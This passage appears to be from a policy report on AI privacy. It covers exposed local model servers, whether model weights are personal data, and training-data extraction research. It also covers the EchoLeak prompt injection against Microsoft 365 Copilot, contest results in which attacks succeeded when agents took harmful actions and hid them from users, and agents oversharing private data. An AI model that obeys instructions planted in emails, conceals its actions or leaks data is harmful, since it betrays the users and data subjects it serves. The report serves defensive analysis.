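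DHS could reduce the burden sooner by granting exceptions for isolated systems. Agencies applying for an exception may describe other protections, but they must also show a compelling need, so low risk alone may not be enough. For the period before removal, the order recommends measures such as monitoring the traffic that enters and leaves an agency and flagging anything unusual. This monitoring could also test whether a server is isolated, because almost any outgoing traffic from an isolated server would be a warning.

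### Open servers and telemetry

The case for exempting local weights assumes that people run them securely, and many do not. By default, Ollama answers only programs on the same machine. An administrator can change one setting to let colleagues reach it over the network, but Ollama has no password system of its own. Unless the administrator adds a firewall or a login, anyone on the internet may be able to use it.

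In their study, SentinelOne and Censys counted 175,108 such servers over 293 days, so fewer were open at any one time, and a home computer whose internet address changed could be counted twice. About 23,000 machines accounted for most of the sightings. Thailand's warning in May 2026 put the number of exposed servers above 300,000. If only one in 100 of the 175,108 handled files as sensitive as the clinic's, a stranger might be able to reach such files on about 1,750 servers.

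These administrators are making the same mistake DeepSeek made with its database. DeepSeek's error exposed far more people at once, but Wiz could report it to a single company, which fixed it for everybody. Closing the exposed Ollama servers would require finding and persuading thousands of owners, many of whom are probably hobbyists. Software updates are similarly harder to deliver, since a provider can repair its own servers overnight, but a clinic that installed Ollama two years ago and has not updated it will still have every flaw researchers have found since.

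Local software can also send data out by design. vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, by default reports technical details to its maker, such as the hardware and the type of model. This reporting, called telemetry, does not include the prompts, and administrators can turn it off. Ollama runs some large models on its maker's cloud servers, using the same commands that run other models locally. A clinic that chose one of these cloud models by mistake would be sending out its patients' notes while believing that they stayed in the building.

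### Enforcing rules without an operator

The Garante could act against DeepSeek's chatbot within two days because there were two companies it could order to comply. It had used the same power against ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI met its demands within weeks because it wanted its Italian users back. The same order would have little effect on downloadable weights. DeepSeek could delete them from its own page, but thousands of people already have copies that they can run without DeepSeek.

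When an organisation runs the model, the regulator can still hold someone responsible. The clinic is the controller for its patients' data, so the Garante could inspect its server, fine it or order it to stop, and a patient can ask the clinic to show or delete what it holds. But the regulator would struggle to discover that the clinic runs a model at all, because an isolated model gives no outward sign that it exists, whereas a hosted service has a website, a privacy policy and users who complain. Scanning the internet for local models would find only the badly protected ones.

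Private individuals who run the model themselves may have no legal duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption may cover a personal agent that reads its owner's messages on the owner's laptop. A friend whose confidences the agent summarises doesn't use the model and has no company to contact about the data. But the friend is also much less exposed than if the owner had pasted the messages into DeepSeek's app, where a stranger could have found them in an open database.

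Supporters of open models see the lack of a central operator as an advantage. *A view from DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists local autonomy without centralised control among their arguments. Without a central operator, no company or government can collect everyone's prompts, though regulators also cannot recall the model.

Regulators still have some power over the software that people use to run models. Identifiable companies make programs such as Ollama and decide whether a server requires a password when an administrator opens it to the network, whether telemetry is on by default, and how clearly the program marks a model that runs in the cloud. A rule on those defaults would reach hobbyists whom regulators will never inspect, and would work equally well for Chinese and American weights. It would not bind people who write their own software or deliberately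 turn the protections off, but most people who leave a server open probably haven't noticed.

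## Whether a model's weights are themselves personal data

A clinic that downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself keeps its patients' notes away from the company that trained the model. But that company trained the model on web pages, many of them about real people, and the weights may hold some of that information.

Suppose a non-user once described his epilepsy on a public patients' forum, under his real name and with his phone number. The developer's software collected the page for training before he deleted it. He might want to object to the copy of the weights on the clinic's server, or ask someone to remove his information from it. His rights depend partly on whether the weights count as personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority, the EU's regulators acting together and the California legislature have given three different answers.

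### Hamburg's answer

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a model's weights are not personal data. Its argument starts with how a model handles text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are chunks usually shorter than a word, and turns each into a number. In HmbBfDI's example, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied), the name becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts the weights to reflect how tokens follow one another in different contexts. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", but according to HmbBfDI it keeps no record about Mia Müller.

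HmbBfDI compared tokens with things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a token, each of those points to a particular person or to something of theirs. HmbBfDI also rejected a comparison with encryption, because a key restores the exact original of an encrypted file and nothing does that for a model's training texts.

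If HmbBfDI was right, storing a model involves no personal data. The man could ask the clinic about its system's inputs and outputs, but he could not demand access to the model or have his data erased from it. Even if the developer had broken the law in training the model, the clinic could lawfully use it. HmbBfDI still advised organisations that run models locally to add filters against attempts to extract training data.

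The argument about tokens would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, because the file stores a name as separate numbers, one for each letter, and no single letter identifies anyone. HmbBfDI's argument about effort was better. Under the court's case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. HmbBfDI thought that extraction attacks failed this test because they require expertise, need the training data to confirm the results, and might break German law if they defeat technical safeguards. Whether it was right depends on how hard extraction is, which researchers can measure.

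### The European Data Protection Board's answer

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information may remain "absorbed" in the weights. It makes no difference that only a machine can read it there.

A model is anonymous under the Opinion only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, "intentionally or not", are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else, taking into account cost, time, available technology and how the developer releases the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer trained it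 unlawfully.

The test covers every person, so one person's details are enough for a model to fail it. Nearly any general-purpose model can give accurate facts about politicians and footballers, so it is hard to see how one could pass. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to a German federal consultation, law professor Pesch (2025) observes that a prompt as simple as "Who is…" can extract training data from a chatbot. She concludes that publicly available models of this kind are personal data.

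Narrower models have a better chance of not counting as personal data. Hamburg's police planned to train camera software on footage of two city squares to recognise dangerous movements. The developer said that nobody could in practice reconstruct the footage from the model, and Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) raised no fundamental objection, according to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026).

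That report also accepts that the Board's Opinion replaces the Hamburg paper. Pesch cites two independent sources who said that HmbBfDI had already dropped its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Mondaq's *Use of Personal Data for AI Training Does Not Violate DMA* describes the court's ruling of 23 May 2025, which concerned whether Meta could train on public Facebook and Instagram posts and so did not settle whether the finished weights are personal data.

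Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, because simple prompts made the models reproduce them. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither decided a question of data protection law.

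### California's answer

California amended its consumer privacy law with AB 1008, which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* quotes the new wording, under which personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This wording sets no threshold for how likely such output must be or how much effort it can take to produce.

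An earlier version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The final wording covers the clinic's working chatbot but may not cover the same weights on a download site, because a file of weights outputs nothing until someone runs it. Filters also matter more under the final wording, since a system that reliably blocks personal information is arguably not capable of outputting it, even if its weights are.

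CCIA (2024), an industry association, asked for a veto and objected that the bill did not define "AI systems". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote the bill, rejected the Hamburg view. She found it "fascinating that anyone would contend that private data is not being stored" in models, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

Even so, AB 1008 might not help the man with epilepsy. California's law does not treat publicly available information as personal information, and he had posted on a public forum. The committee's version would have removed that exemption for data that software collects from websites in bulk.

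### Measuring what a model has memorized

The usual test for memorization gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the exact text. A single attempt can miss passages that the model produces only occasionally. A more informative method calculates the probability of the exact continuation, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in turn:

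p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 98.6%, it reproduces the whole passage about half the time. At 90% per token, it does so about once in 190 attempts, so 200 attempts have a 64% chance of producing the passage at least once.

Personal details are often short, which makes them easier to extract. If a model gives each of a phone number's eight tokens a 90% probability, it would output the whole number 43% of the time. A study that counts only 50-token passages would miss the phone number, and it would also miss paraphrases, although "he has epilepsy" reveals the illness in any wording. Studies can also mistake chance matches for memorization, as HmbBfDI pointed out. A model might guess an employee's email address from the company's usual pattern without ever having seen it.

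The best measurements of memorization in open-weight models use books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) cut books into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, prompted models with the first half of each stretch, and calculated the probability that they would produce the second half. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above 50% for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, such passages covered only 0.13%. A forum post that appeared on one page is much more like the obscure novel, so the model probably had only a small chance of memorizing the man's words. But the developer trained on the words of millions of people, so even a small chance for each could mean that the model memorized many people's words.

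The best-known experiment on extracting personal details is still *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023). They asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually began to produce other text, some of it from its training data. They spent about $200 on queries and found more than 10,000 memorized passages by comparing the output with nine terabytes of web text. About 17% of the outputs they checked for personal information contained memorized details of real people.

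HmbBfDI replied that the $200 did not include the researchers' expertise, their time or the comparison with the training data. That is a fair point about an attacker collecting strangers' details in bulk, but someone who already knows the man could check the phone number by calling it.

Evidence from more recent open-weight models is thinner. In *Model Inversion Attacks on Llama 3* (2025), which Pesch cites, Sivashanmugam got Meta's small Llama 3.2 model to output what looked like passwords, email addresses and account numbers. Meta has not published the model's training data, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of these the model memorized and which it made up.

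*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, by Borkar, Jagielski, Lee and colleagues (2025), avoids that problem because the researchers controlled the data. They added and removed personal details at different stages of training and tested what the models reproduced. Adding some people's details made the models memorize other people's up to 7.5 times as much. In some cases a model began to reproduce details from an early stage of training only after it was trained on similar ones later. A developer who trains a model further after testing it therefore has to test it again.

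Experts still disagree about how large this risk is. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, summarise the 30 submissions to the federal consultation, more than half of them from business. Of the opinions on extraction, 37% were that the risk is real or high and 27% that it is low. Some respondents who considered it low argued that only public figures' data was extracted. One in six respondents thought a model can always be considered anonymous, one in six thought it never can, and the rest wanted to weigh the risk in each case.

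### The same model behind a filter and as a download

The Board's Opinion allows regulators to reach different conclusions about a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, and one that only employees can use. It also recognises that output controls may reduce what people can obtain through queries without limiting what someone who has the model itself can obtain.

Suppose a developer offers a model through a filtered API and also publishes its weights. When someone enters the man's name and the name of the forum, the model gives his phone number 5% of the time. On the API, the filter catches 99% of these answers, so the number gets through once in 2,000 attempts on average. A stranger who tried 1,000 times would have a 39% chance of getting it, and the provider might notice. With the downloaded weights, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance, and nobody else would know.

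With these invented figures, neither version would pass the Board's test for this man. The filter makes the stranger's work 100 times harder, but few people would call the remaining likelihood insignificant. To pass, the filter would have to work much better, or the provider would have to cut off suspicious users early.

Real filters vary a lot. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang (2026) tried to get whole books out of four hosted models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% of the first Harry Potter book without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a whole book almost word for word, but only after a best-of-N jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced about 4% and then refused to continue. Developers have since replaced these models, and extracting a novel differs from extracting personal data such as a phone number, but the results suggest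 that the protection a hosted model offers depends on the provider's effort.

The two versions have opposite effects on two groups of people, those whose data users put into prompts and those in the training data.

| | Filtered API | Downloaded weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor's note about a patient | Goes to the provider | Stays in the clinic |
| What a stranger can do | Send prompts, which the provider can limit and watch | Send unlimited prompts, calculate probabilities, retrain the model |
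| Output filter | Works until someone gets round it | The user can leave it out |
| The man's request for erasure | The provider can block his details | The developer can leave him out of the next model |
| Recall of a faulty model | The provider can switch it off | Existing copies keep working |

A developer can also train a model to refuse to give out private details, and copies of the weights keep that training. But the training is easy to undo, as testers showed with the Zhipu model that worried the House committee chairmen.

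### Who should answer for a downloaded copy

If the weights are personal data, a clinic that downloads them becomes responsible for information about people it has never heard of. Under the Board's Opinion, an organisation that deploys someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The depth of the check depends on the risk, and it should cover the source of the training data and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. HmbBfDI says in its annual report that organisations can hardly prove lawful training for large language models, whose training data mostly come from the open web.

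Like a ban on local weights, this duty could push a small clinic into sending its patients' notes to a provider. But the clinic's copy of the model adds almost nothing to the risk for the man with epilepsy, since thousands of other people already have the file. Pesch makes a similar point about organisations that use a public model for particular tasks, and would focus on the risks of their own processing. The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the key to any personal data the model has memorized, and would assess for each application how likely anyone is to use that key.

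HmbBfDI applied the Board's Opinion this way when it audited LLMoin, a chatbot for Hamburg's public employees. It found that filters and standing instructions to the model limited the risk of extraction enough, partly because only a limited group of employees can use the system. A clinic with a few staff and an isolated server could make the same argument.

The developer's decision to publish the weights deserves much closer scrutiny because nobody can reverse it. D64 (2025), a German digital policy association, calls such a release an irreversible exposure to risk. A regulator could require the developer to test for memorized personal details before publication and report the results. The Board cautions that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it covers. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot respond to a new attack by improving a filter, as a provider can,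 so it needs a wider margin of safety at the start.

### Erasure from weights

The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to correct or erase their data, but a model has no entry for the man that anyone can find and delete. The surest method is to remove his post from the training data and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Machine unlearning instead adjusts the finished weights to remove particular information. Pesch thinks unlearning is usually possible, though laborious, but warns that removing some people's data can make the remaining data easier to extract. One respondent to the federal consultation doubted that it works completely, since a developer could remove every official picture of Mickey Mouse and the model would still have learned about him from all the references and copies.

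That leaves controls around the model, which 76% of the opinions on this question favoured, against 4% for unlearning. LLMoin, for example, has a deny list that lets the city act on requests for correction or erasure without changing the model. But blocking a name also blocks everyone else who has it, and the operator has to keep a list of the people who asked to be forgotten.

A deny list does not work for weights that anyone can download. The developer could publish the list with the weights, but anyone could then see who had asked for erasure, or delete the list. In May 2025 HmbBfDI told Facebook and Instagram users that an objection would protect them only from future training, because models "irrevocably" incorporate the data (*Meta starts AI training with personal data*, 2025). Similarly, the developer of a published model could promise to leave someone's data out of the next version,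 but people would go on using the old one.

Germany's data protection authorities, acting together as the DSK, have asked the EU for specific legal rules on memorized data, and for substitute protections where honouring a request would mean retraining a whole model (*DSGVO-Reform*, 2025). The DSK also wants organisations to tell people explicitly when an AI system processes their data. It does not say what would replace erasure once a model's weights are public.

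### How much attention memorization deserves

Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers and found that most dealt with leaks of training data or chats. They argue that memorization gets too much attention. Their main reason, that people can easily cause harm in other ways, is persuasive.

They give the example of asking ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web by itself, about a particular person. It found the name of the person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often ask for such details in security questions. No one had to extract anything from the weights. If the man's forum post were still online, a search tool would find it more quickly and reliably than any extraction attack, and would give the source.

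Memorization matters more once the original post has been deleted. Pesch notes that a model may still reveal information that a website has deleted or search engines have delisted, which undermines the right to be forgotten. If a model memorized the man's deleted post, it could be one of the few places where a stranger could still find his illness and phone number together. This problem is narrower than the volume of research suggests, but it affects people who have already done what they could to protect themselves.

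The clinic's choice is easier, because extracting training data from weights may not work, and when it does, it mostly yields text that appeared many times online. Downloading the model protects the patient from the exposure of a stored chat, which is much more likely, and leaves the man with epilepsy hardly worse off. For the developer deciding whether to publish the model, the balance depends on what is in the training data.

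That is changing as companies train on private conversations. According to HmbBfDI, Meta trains AI on people's exchanges with its chatbots and gives them no way to object. Meta has also published the weights of its Llama models. If a company trained an open-weight model on chats, the model could memorize information that had never been public, and the company could not take that information back.

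A clinic could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it trained its downloaded model further on 10,000 referral letters and shared the result with other clinics, it might be sharing parts of the letters. Pesch advises focusing on the data used in this extra training, because the organisation chose it and can often remove the names first. Unless the clinic has done that and tested the retrained model, it should protect the new weights as carefully as the letters.

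## EchoLeak: a flaw that let an email draw data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025 security researchers showed that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data from an organisation's mail by sending a single email. An assistant connected to that mail can leak a message that arrived the same day, whereas extracting memorized text from a model's weights takes effort, and much of the extracted text was once public.

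Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's material. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and gives the most relevant passages to a language model along with the question. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an attacker could exploit this search by sending an email, a flaw it named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls it the first "zero-click" flaw in a major AI application, meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything.

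Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public register of security flaws. NIST, the US standards agency, rated it 7.5. They agreed that an attacker needed no account and no help from the victim, and that the potential loss of confidential data was high. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that an attack could spread beyond the faulty component and alter some data.

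Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and published its notice on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its findings. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft wrote in the notice, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, that nobody had exploited the flaw. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Microsoft's account because the company holds the records that would show an attack.

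### How the data could have left

Suppose the clinic in the earlier examples had used Copilot. An attacker sends a receptionist an email containing text written to influence a language model. Days later, with the email still unread, the receptionist asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents, perhaps including the patient's referral letter. The model treats the attacker's text as an instruction, and its answer causes the receptionist's software to send data from those documents to an outside address.

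Microsoft had safeguards against this kind of attack, including a filter for planted instructions and limits on outside links, but Aim Labs bypassed them. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting a customer's administrator could change would have stopped the attack.

The attacker could have taken only what was in the model's context, meaning the text supplied to it during that conversation, which is much less than the whole mailbox. If 20 staff each asked ten questions a day, one question in ten picked up the attacker's email, and each answer drew on a dozen documents, up to 240 documents a day would be exposed. Exposing all 500,000 of the clinic's old emails would take more than five years. The earlier table assumed that a breach exposes everything within reach. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the table overstates the total loss from one attack of this kind,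 though not the harm to a patient whose letter is taken.

Promises never to train on the clinic's data and to delete every prompt immediately would not have helped her, even if Microsoft had kept them. The letter came from the clinic's own mailbox, where it had to be stored anyway, and it leaked while the model was answering, when any model must have the text. Sealed servers like Apple's would not have stopped the attack either. They keep the operator from reading a request, but the model running on them would still follow a planted instruction.

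### The three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), by the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives the best-known account of when such attacks lead to data theft. A system is open to theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Willison applied this account to EchoLeak on the day the flaw became public.

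The underlying weakness is that a model receives the user's request, the documents and any outside text as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry the user's authority. Access to a mailbox gives an agent both private data and untrusted content.

| The clinic's set-up | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated local model that reads patients' letters | Yes | Sometimes | No |
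| Local model with web search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that reads and sends mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Website chatbot that knows only the opening hours | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows both describe local deployment, and only the first is safe from this kind of theft.

Whether data can leave the system is the hardest condition to check. EchoLeak did not need Copilot to have permission to email strangers, because displaying an answer was enough to send data out. A reviewer who only listed Copilot's tools could have missed the problem.

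Fixing one flaw also leaves other routes to the data. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files, according to The Next Web. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that its severity is rated 6.5 by Microsoft and 7.5 in the US vulnerability database, and that Microsoft has dealt with it.

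### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The security firm Gray Swan ran the contest with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Each scenario gave a model a harmless task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the contestant write one piece of the outside content the model would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a specified harmful action and concealed that action in its final answer.

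Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as mail were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 2.51% for coding agents. These rates cover all kinds of harm, not only leaks. In one scenario, for example, the attacker tried to get an email about a contract deadline marked as read.

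Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the rates average over all attempts, including many clumsy ones, and a real attacker would reuse whatever worked. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

The models in that contest date from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent read, about 75 times as many, according to TechRepublic's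 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings.

| Model and date | Setting | Attacker's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Instructions hidden in outside content | 3.77% on average |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
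| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two companies. The Opus 4.6 rows are more informative because the same model went from never failing to failing more than half the time when its environment and the number of attempts changed. A regulator that certified Opus 4.6 based on the coding test would have learned little about an agent that operates a clinic's desktop.

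Zero successes in a test also doesn't prove that an attack never works. If an attack truly worked in 2% of browser scenarios, a test of 129 would still show no successes about 7% of the time. Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. In an older Gray Swan test, a single strong attack beat Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With independent attempts, that second figure would have been 99%. Some scenarios evidently withstand repeated attempts, while others fail quickly.

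### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also disclose private data because it misjudges what a recipient should see. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 936 invented office tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one, a human resources employee asks the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent reads the candidate's background check and includes sensitive details in the update that the manager does not need.

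Guo and colleagues defined a leak as a protected detail reaching someone who should not have it. They had a model play three people, with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and kept a detail on the protected list only if the model's answer in every role was that sharing it would be wrong. They also checked each case against the text of a privacy law or policy. The agents did not see these rules and received no instruction to disclose anything protected.

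All 12 agents leaked often. Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code leaked least, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software leaked most, in 94.4%. These rates don't estimate how often agents leak in normal use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to create pressure, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The comparisons between agents are more useful. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, so the surrounding software made a difference of 11 percentage points.

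Agents were much better at protecting details that look secret than details that reveal a lot in context. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, which would include the patient's standing appointment at a psychiatric clinic.

Agents may also disclose information through actions such as clicks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a study in which web agents on live shopping sites overshared this way five times as often as through written text. A filter that inspects only outgoing messages would miss these disclosures.

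### Removing a condition or training the model

The two main defenses against data theft are for an agent's designers to remove one of Willison's conditions and for the developer to train the model to ignore planted instructions.

The ability to send data out is usually the easiest condition to restrict. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not stop planted instructions from reaching the model or distorting its answers. Willison welcomes it in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* because fixed rules enforce the limits, and the wording of an email cannot create an exception to them.

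But a fixed rule works only if it covers every route by which data can leave. Anthropic restricts the web addresses that Claude can open in ordinary chats. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher found a gap in the restriction and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then closed the gap. Six months earlier, researchers had taken files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent through an address on its list of approved destinations.

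Removing a condition also makes an agent less useful, and there are few measurements of how much. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, acknowledged that Lockdown Mode has "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" and said it was not meant for everyone, but gave no figure. One measurement comes from CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. In CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the outside content. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before the agent acts. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with this protection, against 84% for an unprotected system.

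A loss of seven percentage points is moderate for a clinic that handles psychiatric referrals, though many consumers would probably not accept it. The tasks were artificial, and the size of the loss depends on the policy. An agent barred from contacting new addresses could still send the referral to a psychiatrist the clinic already works with, but it could not book the patient a taxi.

Training interferes much less with the user's tasks. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 97.1% of tasks while leaking in 32.5%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 99.3% while leaking in 93.7%. Whatever makes Opus 5 leak less seems to lower its task success by about two percentage points at most.

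Anthropic combines a trained model with "auto mode", in which software instead of the user decides whether Claude Code may take an action. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test it, made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against the three newest Claude models. In a separate study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers swapped one routine permission request for a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions. This is a problem for rules that rely on a person to approve each step, because most people soon click "OK" without reading.

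Willison accepts that auto mode beats constant approval requests, but he wants more independent tests and doubts that it could catch every malicious software package. He argues that 99% is a failing grade in security because attackers search for the 1% of cases where a defence fails. This argument is persuasive for a bank or a ministry, which attackers will probe patiently. For a small clinic that mostly receives mass-produced attacks, a model that resists nearly all of them removes most of the danger. But the clinic cannot easily tell when an attacker has singled it out, and limiting where the agent can send data protects it in either case.

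Neither defence does much to prevent oversharing, because the hiring manager in the test was a legitimate recipient. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes proposed defences that add privacy instructions to the prompt or ask a model to review each action, but these still depend on a model's judgement. Ordinary software could instead control which data can go to whom. For instance, a clinic could let its agent send diagnoses only to addresses on its list of treating doctors.

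### Which legal duties apply

The GDPR's rule on security of processing is the existing duty that best fits EchoLeak. Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. The rule is technologically neutral, but its requirements depend on architecture, because connecting an agent to a mailbox raises the risk and therefore the standard of security. A flaw does not prove a violation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a successful hack is not enough to show that security was inadequate, although the controller has to prove that it was adequate.

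In EchoLeak, customers could do almost nothing to protect themselves except avoid Copilot, so it makes sense for Microsoft, normally the processor, to have the duty to fix the flaw. But Willison points out that vendors cannot protect people who combine the three conditions themselves, so when an organisation assembles its own agent from separate tools, the security duty falls mainly on that organisation.

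The GDPR's breach notification rules probably did not apply to EchoLeak. A controller must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and a processor must tell the controller without undue delay. But a breach requires that someone actually lost or altered data, or disclosed or accessed it without authority. If nobody exploited EchoLeak, there was no breach, even though the flaw existed for at least four months after Aim Labs reported it. Microsoft wrote that it published its notice for transparency.

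Regulators have good reason not to require public notice of every unfixed flaw, since it would alert attackers too. A regulator could instead require vendors to report serious flaws to it in confidence while they work on a fix. The regulator would then know how long customers were exposed and could ask for the evidence that no one was harmed.

The notification duty also depends on someone noticing the breach. The contestants in Gray Swan's test usually had to hide the attack from the user, and thousands of their attempts succeeded. If Copilot's answer looks normal, the receptionist has nothing to report and the 72 hours never begin. That is another reason for the clinic to keep its own log of what its agent read and sent.

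Routine oversharing is more likely to trigger the duty than a flaw nobody exploited. When an agent sends a background check to the wrong manager, a real person has received personal data they weren't authorized to see, as with a misaddressed email. Minor cases may not need reporting, but the GDPR requires the controller to document every breach. Guo and colleagues link the leaks in their tests to Article 32, to Article 6, which requires a legal basis for using data, and to Article 29, which requires people working for a controller to follow its instructions. They used a language model to make these links, and a regulator might disagree in particular cases.

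Contracts between controllers and processors must already cover security, but the best-known privacy terms concern training and retention. For an agent, the clinic would also want the vendor to identify every route by which data can leave, let the clinic close the routes it does not need, and report serious flaws promptly. The clinic could test whether a route is closed by using the invented patient from the earlier test of no-retention contracts. It would put a harmless instruction in an email telling the agent to send her name to an address the clinic controls, then check whether the name arrives.

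## Personal agents that read private messages

A clinic that connects an agent to its mail has legal duties to the patients whose letters the agent reads. Consumers can now connect similar agents to their own mailboxes, where other people wrote much of the text. *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes the privacy regulator's recent talks with several global technology companies about these agents. The commission is the lead supervisor of those companies under the GDPR because their main EU offices are in Ireland.

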